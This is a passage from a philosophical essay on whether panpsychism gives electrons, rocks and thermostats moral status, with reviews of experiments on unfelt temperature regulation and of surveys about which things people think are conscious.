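The argument also moves too quickly from matter to rocks. Most panpsychists consider a rock an aggregate, so they accept step 2 for its particles but not for the rock itself. If step 1 is true, the electrons in a rock have moral status and the rock has none of its own. This makes the conclusion about rocks less strange, but a kilogram of granite contains about 3 × 10²⁶ electrons, and if each of them matters, kicking the rock is no longer morally trivial.

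### Grey, and a fall down the stairs

In *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) ask whether electrons would matter morally at all if they had experience, how much they would matter, and whether we would have reason to act differently. They call these the questions of standing, status and reasons.

They assume that anything that can be better or worse off has moral status. To test whether having experiences is enough for this, they imagine a subject called Grey, whose only experience is of a uniform grey field that never changes and is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. It is hard to see how anything could be good or bad for him.

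Gottlieb and Fischer reply that this depends on what welfare is. Some philosophers think it consists of several goods, including pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Some also think that merely having an experience is a way of knowing it. If both views are right, Grey has a little knowledge, which is one of these goods, and so does an electron with any experience. A drawback of this reply is that Grey's knowledge never grows or shrinks. Someone who accepted the reply could say that Grey benefits from existing, but could not name anything that would improve his life while it remained the life described.

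Their stronger argument is that electrons are probably not like Grey if panpsychism is true. They start from two constraints that the philosopher Pat Lewtas proposed. Particles should have experiences no more complex than we need to explain human experience, and someone who knew what the particles felt and how they were arranged should in principle be able to work out what the person feels.

Suppose Jane watches a pink and yellow sunset. Her electrons need not see a striped sky, but their experiences cannot be too unlike colour, or nobody could work out her experience from theirs. Then Jane falls down the stairs and breaks a bone. Gottlieb and Fischer do not see how her agony could follow from her particles' experiences if none of those were at all pleasant or unpleasant. If they are right, electrons have valenced experiences, meaning pleasant or unpleasant ones, and narrow sentientists would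 also have to grant them moral status.

A panpsychist could answer that the unpleasantness of pain consists in something else. The philosopher Chris Heathwood explains it by the sufferer's desires, and Colin Klein thinks the painfulness of a pain is a kind of inner command. Gottlieb and Fischer reply that people usually become panpsychists because they think such reductions of experience fail, so it is unclear why a panpsychist would accept one here.

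Roelofs and Kuske question whether valence has to be basic, suggesting that it might arise when experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant blend or combine in a certain way. Morozov objects that a panpsychist who lets valence reduce to something else loses the advantage over ordinary physicalism, while one who lets it simply emerge accepts the sort of emergence that panpsychism was meant to avoid. The objection fails because the suggestion reduces valence to other experiences, not to matter without experience. Panpsychists need some blending anyway, since otherwise the argument from Jane's fall would also imply that electrons experience jealousy and the smell of coffee.

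The way electrons repel one another fits pleasure as well as it fits distress. Roelofs and Kuske note two ways to read this. If there is some other reason to think particles must have valence, we cannot tell whether they feel pleasure or distress. If there is no other reason, the equal fit is some evidence that they feel neither.

### Five people and 2,500 pigs

If electrons matter, they might matter so little that we could ignore them. Gottlieb and Fischer illustrate how this could work with a case in which five people and 2,500 pigs are about to suffer ten minutes of pain, and we can help only one group. Unitarians about moral status count equal amounts of welfare equally, whoever has them, while hierarchical views allow a unit of one being's welfare to count for more than a unit of another's.

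On a hierarchical view, we might multiply human welfare by 1 and pig welfare by 0.001. If our help saves each individual 5 units of welfare, helping the people is worth 25 and helping the pigs 12.5. A unitarian cannot discount the pigs' welfare, but may think that a pig has less to lose. If each pig would lose only 0.005 units, the result is the same. A philosopher who did both would get a much smaller number:

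| Method | Five people | 2,500 pigs |
|---|---|---|
| A pig's welfare counts for less | 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 | 5 × 0.001 × 2,500 = 12.5 |
| A pig has less welfare to lose | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.005 × 2,500 = 12.5 |
| Both | 5 × 1 × 5 = 25 | 0.005 × 0.001 × 2,500 = 0.0125 |

Gottlieb and Fischer consider it strange to count a pig as having less welfare and then also discount that welfare, if the only reason for the discount is that the pig has less of it, because this counts the same difference twice. Their figures are only illustrative, and with more than 5,000 pigs, the pigs would instead outweigh the five people under either method used alone. The electrons in a kilogram of granite would also outweigh the five people if each electron stood to lose more than about 8 × 10⁻²⁶ weighted units. A view that attributes some welfare to every electron must therefore give that welfare an extremely small weight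 to keep rocks from mattering more than people.

One could justify giving electrons a small weight by saying they are replaceable. A new rosemary bush can take the place of one that dies, but a new child does not make up for the loss of the first. Gottlieb and Fischer ask what makes the child irreplaceable. If it is having a point of view, panpsychists think electrons have one too. If it is self-consciousness, newborn babies may be replaceable. Some philosophers also think that every experience includes a slight awareness of oneself, in which case electrons might be self-conscious too.

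A better answer might be that a child's past shapes who the child is. By contrast, physicists can find no difference between an electron that has spent a billion years in a star and one that has not. This would justify treating electrons as replaceable, but it would not show that an electron's pain, while it lasted, mattered less than a person's.

Gottlieb and Fischer argue that how much welfare a being can have depends on how long it lives as well as on how good or bad a moment can be for it, so electrons may not have much less welfare to gain or lose than people do. As far as physicists know, electrons do not decay, and Lewtas argues that their experience never pauses, just as their mass does not come and go. An electron that has existed for most of the universe's 13.8 billion years has lasted as long as about 170 million human lives of 80 years. Even if its best and worst moments are 170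 million times milder than ours, it has had as much capacity for welfare as a person has in a lifetime.

This total matters only when we can affect all of an electron's future, for instance by destroying it. If we are deciding whom to spare ten minutes of pain, the electron's long life is irrelevant, and we need to consider only how bad those ten minutes would be for it.

### What would hurt an electron

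Everything we do moves electrons around, but moving an electron need not make it better or worse off. The clearest case in which we might affect an electron's welfare is pair annihilation. When an electron meets a positron, its antiparticle, both can vanish and leave two photons, or particles of light. Experimenters cause this in particle accelerators. Gottlieb and Fischer suggest treating it as the electron's death. Many philosophers think death is bad for someone when it deprives them of a good future, and good for them when it spares them a bad one.

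This argument could fail in several ways. Epicureans think that death is neither good nor bad for the one who dies. Physicists may also discover that electrons are not fundamental and that we cannot affect whatever is. Gottlieb and Fischer think the most serious problem is that we have no idea whether electrons are doing well or badly, so we cannot tell whether annihilation spares them bad lives or deprives them of good ones.

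Gottlieb and Fischer accept that if pain is bad, it is bad for whatever feels it, including an electron. But nobody knows what pains an electron. If eels kept away from one another, we would have evolutionary and physiological reasons to think they disliked being close. Electrons repel one another, but we have no such reasons to think they dislike being close. If plants turned out to be conscious, their welfare would be easier to judge, since we have some idea of what harms a plant. Gottlieb and Fischer compare electrons to sentient aliens too far away for us to affect, who would deserve our concern but make no difference to our decisions.

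When a thermostat's contact closes, a current flows and electrons drift along the wire. A panpsychist cannot say whether the electrons enjoy this, and has no reason to think they care about the temperature of the room. An open window frustrates the thermostat's goal, but that goal does not belong to the electrons. On this view, panpsychism may give the matter in a thermostat moral status without giving anyone a reason to help the thermostat reach its goal.

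Gottlieb and Fischer conclude that panpsychists can reasonably accept that electrons have moral status. They compare panpsychism with the philosopher David Lewis's modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as ours, which implies that some worlds contain talking donkeys. Lewis thought that people overestimate how badly this conflicts with common sense, since our world still has no talking donkeys. The conflict would be much worse if his view implied, as Mark Heller has argued it does, that we may let children drown. Panpsychism conflicts with common sense about what matters, but on their account it doesn't require us to do anything as terrible as letting children drown.

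Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?*, raises a case that their defence does not cover. He presents a letter from "Vincent", who claims to be Coleman's visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes vision. Vincent has billions of neurons, which by Coleman's figures is far more than a cat's brain has, but he has no control over his work and compares himself to a slave. Panpsychists often think that consciousness becomes richer as physical organisation becomes more complex. Coleman argues that they would struggle to justify attributing consciousness to a cat but not to Vincent.

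We can guess better about Vincent than about an electron, and better still about the parts of the brain that are active when someone is in pain. A panpsychist could rule out such subjects by borrowing the exclusion rule from integrated information theory, or by supposing that new subjects appear only at the level of particles and whole animals. Coleman considers the second option contrived. He also points out that we could not free Vincent without killing the person he belongs to. If some brain regions do have mental lives of their own, panpsychism raises more troubling moral problems about them than about rocks.

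### Conservative, moderate and radical results

Roelofs and Kuske, adapting terms from Kammerer, sort the possible ethical consequences of panpsychism into three kinds. Conservative consequences leave our ethics as it was, moderate ones change it in familiar ways, and radical ones overturn it. Which kind follows depends on which things have experience and what kind of experience matters.

| What has experience | What kind matters | What has moral status | Result |
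|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Any | Everything, including rocks and thermostats | Radical |
| Particles and some larger things, such as animals | Any | The particles and those larger things | Radical |
| Particles and some larger things | Pleasant or unpleasant, found even in particles | The particles and any larger things that feel good or bad | Radical |
| Particles and some larger things | Pleasant or unpleasant, found only in living things | Living things that feel good or bad | Moderate |
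| Particles and some larger things | Pleasant or unpleasant, found only in animals we already care about | Those animals | Conservative |

Only the combination in the top row gives a rock or a thermostat moral status of its own. Even then, it is hard to say what we would owe it. Roelofs and Kuske cite the philosopher Simon James, who points out that we call a chip in a vase damage because we have ideas about what a vase should be like. From a detached point of view, the vase has only changed from one state to another. If someone splits a rock, there are two rocks, and it is unclear for whom that is worse. A broken thermostat seems more obviously damaged, but only because people want it to work.

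Roelofs and Kuske call Gottlieb and Fischer's position disquieting rather than radical. If it were true, beings that matter would be all around us, and we could only carry on, perhaps occasionally reminding ourselves, respectfully, that they are there. Roelofs and Kuske think most versions of panpsychism have moderate consequences. Their typical panpsychist is confident about insects and unsure about plants, while non-panpsychists are often confident about mammals and birds but unsure about insects. Even this could be awkward. Goff has noted that vegans who came to think plants are sentient might wonder what they could still eat.

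Morozov is more worried. He considers four ways panpsychists might avoid giving moral status to everything, or accept that conclusion, and thinks none is fully satisfactory.

Panpsychists can say that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count morally, or only those that give a being reasons to act. Morozov objects that we cannot rule out such experiences in particles, and that we should prudently limit our dealings with anything that might feel pain. This advice makes sense for his slime, because we suspect that prodding would hurt it. It does not help with electrons, since leaving an electron alone may be as bad for it as disturbing it. We also could not limit our dealings with electrons much, because an adult's body contains about 2 × 10²⁸ of them.

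Many panprotopsychists think that qualities such as redness or painfulness exist in basic matter without anyone experiencing them. Morozov replies that they must then explain how subjects who experience these qualities arise, and that this is just as hard as explaining how experience arises.

Kammerer has suggested that pain is bad because of how the sufferer evaluates it, not because of a special inner feel. A panpsychist could adopt this view and deny moral status to anything too simple to evaluate its experiences. But Morozov thinks it would be wrong to torment the slime for fun, even though the slime cannot evaluate anything.

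A panpsychist can accept that rocks and thermostats have a moral claim. Morozov calls this the Manichaean strategy, after an ancient religion whose followers believed that all nature has a soul, and that even walking on the ground or working the fields caused it pain and was sinful. Some panpsychists welcome a milder version because it supports duties to the environment. Morozov replies that our concern about pollution and climate change is mostly concern for people and animals, so it gives little support to the idea that we would owe anything to a lifeless environment.

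He concludes that the normative problem is a serious obstacle to panpsychism but does not refute it. His objection to narrowing what matters is the most important of the four for thermostats, because it relies on a mere possibility of suffering. If that possibility is enough, the argument needs panpsychism only to have some chance of being true.

### A small chance times a large number

In *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, published on Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik argues that suffering in basic physical processes may deserve a great deal of weight. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and there are about 10¹⁰ people on Earth. If each atom had more than 10⁻⁷⁰ times the sentience of a person, the atoms together would have more sentience than humanity. Tomasik sees no clear point at which a process becomes too simple to count. A hand that jerks back from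 a hot stove and two protons that push each other apart can both be described as withdrawing when a certain condition holds.

That comparison would support concern for protons only if we cared about the jerk of the hand itself, not just the pain that usually accompanies it. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that nobody can rule out suffering in bacteria or in fundamental physics, but doubts that it is widespread. But Tomasik's calculation does not require such suffering to be likely, since a large enough number of possible sufferers can make up for almost any small chance.

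The same reasoning applies to thermostats. Suppose there are a billion of them, each in a room with the window open on a cold night. Suppose there is one chance in a million that thermostats have experiences that matter, and that if they do, the night is a thousandth as bad for a thermostat as a cold night is for a person. The expected harm, in cold nights for one person, is

10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 1.

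For each window, that comes to a billionth of a cold night, or about 30 millionths of a second of cold for a person who sleeps eight hours. That is too little to be worth getting out of bed for, but if a manufacturer could spare all billion thermostats by changing one line of software, that might seem worth a few minutes' work.

So far, the calculation assumes that an open window is bad for a thermostat that can feel, but such a thermostat might equally enjoy running the heater. Let q be the probability that an open window is bad for a thermostat with feelings, and suppose that otherwise it is good for the thermostat by the same amount. The expected benefit of closing all the windows is then 1 × (2q − 1).

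| Chance that an open window is bad for a feeling thermostat | Expected benefit of closing a billion windows |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 cold night avoided |
| 60% | 0.2 |
| 51% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 49% | −0.02 |

If q is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is zero, even for a trillion thermostats or 10⁸⁰ atoms. We might also think we have no basis for choosing a value for q. The expected benefit could then be anything between −1 and 1, and the calculation would again give no guidance.

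A precautionary rule does no better. It might require us to assume that a possible harm will happen and to ask whether the benefits of acting justify that harm. But either closing the window or leaving it open could be the harmful choice, so the rule counts against both.

Some philosophers would stop the calculation earlier by ignoring very small probabilities, with proposed cut-offs ranging from one in ten thousand to one in ten quadrillion. One proposal, made with AI systems in mind and meant to be generous to sceptics, is that we owe a being some consideration if there is at least a one in a thousand chance that it is conscious. If the thermostat's chance is one in a million, it falls well short. But someone who gives panpsychism a one in a hundred chance of being true, and thinks that if it is true there is a one in ten chance that a thermostat as a whole has experience, would put the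 thermostat's chance at one in a thousand, which meets the threshold.

If a thermostat passed this threshold, we would only have to ask whether our actions might harm it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that it is conscious and, if it is, one chance in two that an open window is bad for it. The chance of harm is then one in two thousand. That is below the threshold, so anyone who also applies the threshold to particular harms may ignore the window.

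### Whether research could reveal the sign

In 2006 Tomasik wrote that since we do not know what it is like to be a rock, the expected effect of our actions on lifeless matter is zero. He now thinks this reasoning moves "too fast", because a little more reflection might reveal that happiness and suffering in physics are not perfectly balanced. The table shows why even a slight imbalance matters. For a billion thermostats, moving q from 50 to 51 per cent is worth a fiftieth of a cold night. If all the atoms in the universe matter as much as 10¹⁰ people, the same change affects the equivalent of 200 million people.

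He adds that some ethical views give suffering more weight than happiness. Suppose suffering counts double, and an electron is equally likely to be enjoying one unit of happiness or enduring one unit of suffering. Its expected value is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so annihilating it would seem to be an improvement. But annihilation also produces photons, which may have experiences too if all fundamental things do. Counting suffering double also does not help decide what to do with the window, which might change what a thermostat feels but not whether it exists. Turning its suffering into happiness would gain 3 units and turning its happiness into suffering would lose 3, so if both are equally likely, the expected change is still zero.

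Gottlieb and Fischer consider the objection that, because there are so many electrons, we should at least spend heavily on finding out what is good for them. They answer that we would not know how to begin, and that a tiny chance of success creates a duty only if we must always maximise expected value, which is controversial. Even if we must, the case for such research on thermostats is weak. If it had one chance in a million of revealing what they feel, and we used the answer to spare a billion thermostats every night for ten years, the expected benefit would be less than a hundredth of one cold night.

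There are so many atoms that this method could justify almost any expense for their sake, which is a reason to distrust it. Tomasik himself warns that we could invent countless arguments in which a tiny chance of something enormous outweighs everything else. He also points out that the result depends on the unit we choose. Suppose we think it equally likely that a person matters as much as a thousand thermostats or as much as a trillion. If we measure value in people, a thermostat is worth about 0.0005 of a person on average, so 2,000 thermostats equal one person. If we measure it in thermostats, a person is worth about 500 billion of them on average. The same opinions therefore give exchange rates that differ by a factor of 250 million.

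Tomasik therefore does not set priorities by numbers alone. He suggests dividing one's effort among several moral outlooks, with perhaps 10 per cent for clear cases such as the suffering of higher animals and 25 per cent for the most speculative, including physics. This keeps atoms from taking all our attention but leaves open what we should do for them.

We would be more likely to learn about thermostats from research that started with creatures that can report what they feel and led to a general theory of what makes a state feel bad.

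## Experiments on regulation that people do not feel

People can report what they feel, but their bodies also regulate many things they do not feel. Pupils narrow in bright light and kidneys adjust the water in the blood without anyone noticing. Temperature is the best case to compare with a thermostat, because people control it both automatically and in response to what they feel. They sweat and shiver without deciding to, and they close the window because they feel cold.

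### Sweating, shivering and putting on a coat

*Temperature Monitoring and Perioperative Thermoregulation* (Sessler, 2008) reviews how the body controls its temperature and how anaesthetics disturb this. An awake person's core temperature normally stays within a band 0.2 to 0.4 °C wide. The person sweats when it rises above the band, and blood vessels in the skin narrow to keep heat in when it falls below. Shivering starts about a degree lower. In the notation for a room thermostat, γ is 0.1 to 0.2 °C, compared with 0.5 °C for the heater in the earlier example.

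The body regulates its temperature using signals from the hypothalamus (a region at the base of the brain), the skin, the spinal cord and the deep tissues of the chest and abdomen, and each response has its own threshold. Sessler therefore rejects the simplest model, in which a single temperature in the hypothalamus switches every response on or off. The system still works by negative feedback, so it is goal-directed.

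People also regulate their temperature through behaviour, such as putting on a coat or moving into the shade. Sessler calls this the most powerful kind of control and writes that it requires a conscious perception of body temperature. The skin supplies about half of the input that drives behaviour, but only 10 to 20 per cent of the input for automatic responses. People can detect a rise of 0.003 °C on the forehead, but they sense changes deep in the body poorly. Automatic responses therefore depend mostly on temperatures deep in the body, which people can hardly feel.

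The claim that regulating temperature through behaviour requires conscious perception is plausible for people putting on coats, but too strong as a general rule. Sessler also mentions fish that swim to water that keeps their temperature nearly constant, a goldfish that learned to regulate its water temperature by pushing a button, and bacteria that move towards their best temperature. If all such behaviour required conscious perception, bacteria would have to be capable of it.

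### Shivering under an anaesthetic

An anaesthetised patient cannot put on a coat, but the body's automatic responses to temperature continue in a weaker form. Matsukawa and colleagues (1995), in *Propofol Linearly Reduces the Vasoconstriction and Shivering Thresholds*, studied five healthy men on four days each, once without the anaesthetic propofol and once at each of three doses. Each day they warmed the men until the men sweated, then cooled them until the blood vessels in their fingertips narrowed and they shivered. They defined shivering as a rise in oxygen consumption to 125 per cent of its resting value.

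At the highest dose, 8 micrograms per millilitre of blood, the men were fully anaesthetised but still sweated and shivered. Each additional microgram per millilitre lowered the threshold for narrowing the vessels by about 0.6 °C and the threshold for shivering by about 0.7 °C, but raised the threshold for sweating by only about 0.1 °C. At the highest dose, shivering began at a core temperature about 3 °C lower than on the day without propofol.

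Sessler reports that general anaesthetics typically widen the range of core temperatures that the body leaves uncorrected to between 2 and 4 °C, about ten times its normal width. *Effect of Prewarming on Perioperative Hypothermia* (2023) gives 34.5 °C as the usual core temperature below which the skin's blood vessels narrow during general anaesthesia. An unconscious patient therefore behaves like a thermostat with a very wide gap between its thresholds. If the patient's core cools from 37 to 35 °C on the operating table, the body may make no correction until it has cooled another half a degree.

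The propofol experiment is limited evidence about experience. It involved only five men, and because of an error, one of them received about half the intended concentration while he was shivering. The researchers measured thresholds and did not look for signs of experience. Patients sometimes report dreams after propofol, so someone who cannot respond may still be experiencing something. The experiment shows that temperature control continues in people too deeply anaesthetised to do anything about the cold themselves, but it does not show that they felt nothing.

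Spinal and epidural anaesthesia are more informative because the patient is usually awake. The anaesthetist numbs the lower body by blocking nerves at the spine. Above the block, blood vessels still narrow and muscles still shiver, but only when core temperature is about 0.6 °C lower than the level that usually triggers these responses. Sessler writes that these patients typically become too cold without sensing it. In one study, anaesthetists' impressions of which patients were cold did not match which patients were below 36 °C.

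These patients can say how they feel, but their reports do not track the temperature that their bodies are regulating. They are still conscious and feel other things, including shivering if it starts. The example shows that a person's temperature can be too low, and their body can be set to correct it, without the person feeling cold.

### Rats that still worked for heat

If automatic control can run without a feeling of cold, perhaps behaviour is the sign of feeling. Weiss and Laties (1961) taught rats in a cold chamber to press a lever for short bursts of heat from an infrared lamp. Most of the rats did not press it at first, but one began almost immediately. Pressing a lever has no natural connection with warmth, so a rat that presses one for heat has learned to do so, whereas a thermostat never learns.

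Later researchers separated this kind of behaviour from automatic control by damaging the preoptic area, a region at the front of the hypothalamus. Lipton (1968), Carlisle (1969), and Satinoff and Rutstein (1970) found that rats with such damage had badly impaired automatic control but still worked for heat in the cold or for relief from heat. *The lateral parabrachial nucleus, but not the thalamus, mediates thermosensory pathways* (Yahiro, Kataoka and colleagues, 2017) also cites a 1981 experiment in which rats with this damage became dangerously cold in a cold chamber but kept their temperature up if they could work for heat.

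Almeida, Steiner and colleagues (2006), in *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, found the same separation without levers. They used an electric current to destroy the preoptic area on both sides of rats' brains. The rats' body temperature fell when they were confined at 17 °C, and rose so quickly at 28 °C that the researchers halved the planned two hours to avoid heat stroke. They then let the rats move freely along a two-metre channel, 15 °C at one end and 30 °C at the other. After a small dose of a bacterial toxin, the damaged rats moved to the warmth and developed a normal fever, as undamaged rats did. After a large dose, both groups moved to the cold. The researchers report that the damaged rats also chose normally after simple heating or cooling, but do not print those data.

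The preoptic area also affects behaviour, so the brain does not divide cleanly into an unfeeling thermostat there and another region containing the feeling that drives behaviour. Yahiro and colleagues mention rats that preferred warmer surroundings after a different kind of damage to the preoptic area, and an experiment in which stimulating certain cells there made animals seek the cold. *Vertebrate behavioral thermoregulation* (2024) describes the preoptic area as a control module that acts on both automatic and behavioural responses.

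The second difficulty is that rats cannot report feelings. Yahiro and colleagues tested whether rats choosing between temperatures need the pathway that carries temperature signals from the skin through the thalamus to the cortex, which people use to perceive how warm or cold their skin is. They destroyed the part of the thalamus in this pathway in five rats and compared them with five others. Each rat could walk between a plate at 28 °C and one at either 15 or 38 °C. Both groups strongly preferred the 28 °C plate. Afterwards, cooling the skin changed electrical activity in the touch area of the cortex in the comparison rats but not in those with thalamic damage.

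The researchers temporarily silenced a different region, the lateral parabrachial nucleus in the brainstem. The rats lost both preferences and spent more than half the test on the hot plate. In a separate test, rats that had to stay on a hot plate overheated, and their brain temperature peaked at about 38.5 °C.

| What researchers disabled in rats | Automatic control | Choosing or working for a comfortable temperature |
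|---|---|---|
| Preoptic area, by electric current | Badly impaired | Kept |
| Thalamic relay to the cortex | Not measured in this experiment | Kept |
| Lateral parabrachial nucleus | Failed on a hot plate | Lost |

These results could mean that rats choose comfortable temperatures without feeling anything, or that discomfort arises in some other part of the brain and does not require perceiving the temperature of the skin. Yahiro and colleagues lean towards the second view, since they go on to ask which circuits produce comfort and discomfort. Their results do not show which is right, because they recorded from only one area of the cortex, in lightly anaesthetised rats, and signals may reach other areas by other routes. With five rats in each group, they could also have missed a modest difference in preference.

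*Parabrachial opioidergic projections to preoptic hypothalamus mediate behavioral and physiological thermal defenses* (2021) adds that neurons running from the parabrachial region to the preoptic area drive both automatic defences against heat and aversion. But researchers infer aversion from what animals avoid, and avoidance is behaviour, so the finding will not convince anyone who doubts that behaviour shows feeling.

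### A frog without a brain

People disputed whether purposeful movement is evidence of feeling long before these experiments. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on frogs whose heads he had cut off, leaving the spinal cord. When he put acid on a frog's skin, it wiped the place with the foot on the same side. If he cut off that foot, the frog tried to wipe with the stump, failed, and then often used the other foot.

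The brainless frog's wiping is plastic and persistent in Ernest Nagel's terms, since the frog reaches the same result by another route when the first fails. Pflüger argued that if we explain an intact frog's wiping by its feeling the acid, we should explain the same movement the same way when the brain is missing. He concluded that the spinal cord has its own consciousness.

The philosopher Hermann Lotze rejected this in a review the same year. He thought that intelligence had helped to form such movements while the frog still had its brain, and that they now ran mechanically. A pianist can play a practised scale while thinking about dinner. On this view, the movement is purposeful because of the frog's past, and it is not evidence of what the cord feels now.

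A 1980 result suggests that the spinal cord is more than a store of fixed habits. In *The spinal frog takes into account the scheme of its body during the wiping reflex*, Fukson, Berkinblit and Feldman cut a frog's spinal cord off from its brain, then irritated the skin of a forelimb. The hind leg's movement depended on both the position of the forelimb and the patch of skin they irritated. If the cord had only one stored movement for each patch, the hind leg would have missed when the forelimb was in a different position.

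If the irritated spot is 2 cm from the shoulder along a straight forelimb, and the limb makes an angle θ with the body, the spot is 2 cos θ cm along the body from the shoulder and 2 sin θ cm out from the body. With the limb flat against the body, it is 2 cm along and 0 cm out, and with the limb at a right angle, it is 0 cm along and 2 cm out. Because the spot's position depends on the angle, the cord has to combine a signal from the skin with a signal about the joint to aim correctly.

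This result counts against the crudest version of Lotze's explanation, but it gives little support to Pflüger's. A factory robot with a sensor in each joint does the same trigonometry, and few people would infer from its accuracy that it feels its arm. Lotze could also say that the spinal cord acquired the whole rule rather than a list of movements. Both sides could accept the experiment's measurements of where the leg went.

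The cord's abilities are also uneven. In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz slowly heated frogs in water. An intact frog tried to escape at about 25 °C, but a frog without a brain stayed where it was. A brainless frog can therefore deal skilfully with acid on its skin but do nothing about heat that will kill it. Pflüger could have replied that the cord feels acid but not slow warming, or that it feels the warming but cannot organise an escape.

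In 1874 the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley compared the frog with people whose spinal cords had been severed by injury. If somebody tickles the soles of such a man's feet, his legs may pull away vigorously, but he says that he feels nothing. Huxley thought this was good reason to believe that the frog feels nothing when it wipes off the acid. He admitted that logic could not refute someone who insisted that the cord below the injury is conscious but cannot communicate with the brain.

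### Pointing at a light one does not see

Blindsight seems to show that people can do things more complex than reflexes without experience. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues described a patient, D.B., who was blind in part of his visual field after surgery on his visual cortex. When they asked him to guess, he could point to lights in the blind area and tell an X from an O far better than chance, although he said he did not see them.

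Patients like D.B. may experience more than their reports suggest. Some describe a vague sense that something is there. A patient may also say "I didn't see it" because the experience was too unclear for them to call it seeing. In 2008, Morten Overgaard and colleagues had a patient rate the clarity of her experience on a scale with several grades, and her accuracy rose and fell with her ratings. In 2021 the philosopher Ian Phillips argued that blindsight is severely degraded conscious vision. Blindsight is therefore weaker evidence than it once seemed that behaviour can be guided without experience. It also concerns detecting things more than pursuing goals.

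### A part that cannot report

In all these cases, someone can answer that a part of the body feels something that the person does not. The man's report comes from his brain, not his severed cord, so it is not evidence about whether the cord feels anything. The patient with the numb legs may likewise have a hypothalamus that feels cold. Coleman's letter from "Vincent", a visual cortex with a mental life of its own, makes the same suggestion.

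Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. If researchers then show a picture only to the right half, the patient typically says they saw nothing, because speech usually depends on the left half. Yet the patient's left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out the matching object. Many people think the right half saw the picture, so a part that cannot speak may still have experience.

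But the right half of the brain gives other signs, such as following simple instructions and choosing sensibly among objects, and the hypothalamus gives none of these. The hypothalamus could not report feelings even if it had them, so the lack of a report is not evidence for or against its having them. Anyone who thinks that it feels cold needs some other reason. Someone who accepts hidden feeling wherever there is regulation must also accept it in the pupils, the gut and the kidneys, and no report from the person could be a counterexample.

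A better approach is to find abilities that people have only when they are aware of something, then look for those abilities in parts that cannot report. In 1998 Robert Clark and Larry Squire trained people to blink at a tone by following it with a puff of air to the eye. If the puff overlapped with the tone, people learned whether or not they noticed the connection. If a short gap separated the tone and the puff, only those who noticed the connection learned. Other researchers have disputed the result, but it is the right kind of evidence because it links an ability to experience in people who can say what they noticed.

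In 1998, James Grau and colleagues cut rats' spinal cords and shocked a leg whenever it dropped. The rats learned to hold the leg up, while rats that received the same shocks regardless of leg position did not. The spinal cord can therefore learn something without the brain, which makes it a better candidate for feeling than a thermostat. But people learn many things without noticing, so this kind of learning would be strong evidence of feeling only if it turned out to depend on awareness in us.

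These experiments undermine the inference from a thermostat's behaviour to its experience. People's bodies can hold a temperature steady while the people themselves feel no cold, so the fact that a device does so is not a good reason to think it feels cold. The experiments could not show that a thermostat has no experience, because it might have a kind of experience that brings no abilities with it, as Chalmers would allow.

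### A test of two theories on human brains

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an unusually large test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory in *Nature*. Supporters of each theory had agreed in advance on what it predicted. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images, including faces, objects and letters, for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with scanners, with magnetic sensors outside the head and, in some patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

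The results only partly matched the predictions of each theory. Visual areas and part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did, as supporters of integrated information theory had predicted, but the researchers did not find the lasting synchrony they had also predicted between areas there. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of frontal activity when the image disappeared, but this was mostly absent.

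The experiment provides little evidence about thermostats, and a clear win for either side would not have provided much more. All the participants were awake people with a cortex who could easily see the images, and the experiment tested which activity in such a brain goes with what the person sees. It included nothing that could show whether anything without a cortex can see or feel.

The predictions also did not directly test the parts of the theories that matter here. A burst of activity in the frontal cortex would not show whether four units with a workspace have experience, and synchrony at the back of the brain would not show whether a contact held by a magnet does. Thermostats could have some experience even if both theories are wrong about the human cortex, and could have none even if either theory is right about it.

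## Surveys of which things people think have minds

Most people judge, without experimental evidence, that thermostats and rocks do not matter morally. Arguments that use the thermostat to show that having a goal is not enough for moral status rely on this judgement, as do arguments that use the rock to refute panpsychism. Surveys rarely ask whether anyone can wrong a thermostat, but some ask which things are conscious.

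### From cats to thermostats

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey conducted in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, about four in five of them in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. On a question about theories of consciousness, 77 people, 7.5 per cent of those who answered, accepted or leaned towards panpsychism. About 1,090 people answered another question, "for which groups are some members conscious?"

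Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026), in *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, put almost the same question to people at two conferences in 2025, one about infants and the other the annual meeting of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. They received 247 responses. They also quote a 2018–19 survey, taken at the association's meetings, that included rocks and thermostats. The table gives the percentage who thought each thing conscious.

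| | Philosophers, 2020 | Two conferences, 2025 | Association meetings, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 88.6 | 92 | 91 (dogs) |
| Fish | 65.3 | 74 | 60 |
| Flies | 34.5 | 48 | not asked |
| Worms | 24.2 | 41 | 26 |
| Plants | 7.2 | 21 | 8 (trees) |
| Particles | 2.0 | 5 | not asked |
| Rocks | not asked | not asked | 3 |
| Thermostats | not asked | not asked | 1 |

The gap between rocks and thermostats is too small to show that these researchers rank thermostats lower. But if they had taken goal-directed behaviour as a sign of consciousness, we would expect thermostats to rank above rocks, and they did not.

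Only 22 of the philosophers favoured consciousness in particles, fewer than a third of the number who favoured panpsychism, and 973 rejected it. Not everyone answered both questions. Some panpsychists may also think that the fundamental things are fields, or the whole cosmos, rather than particles, and others may use the word "panpsychism" more loosely. Similarly, in the 2025 survey, 36 people counted panpsychist theories among the most promising, but only 13 thought any particles conscious.

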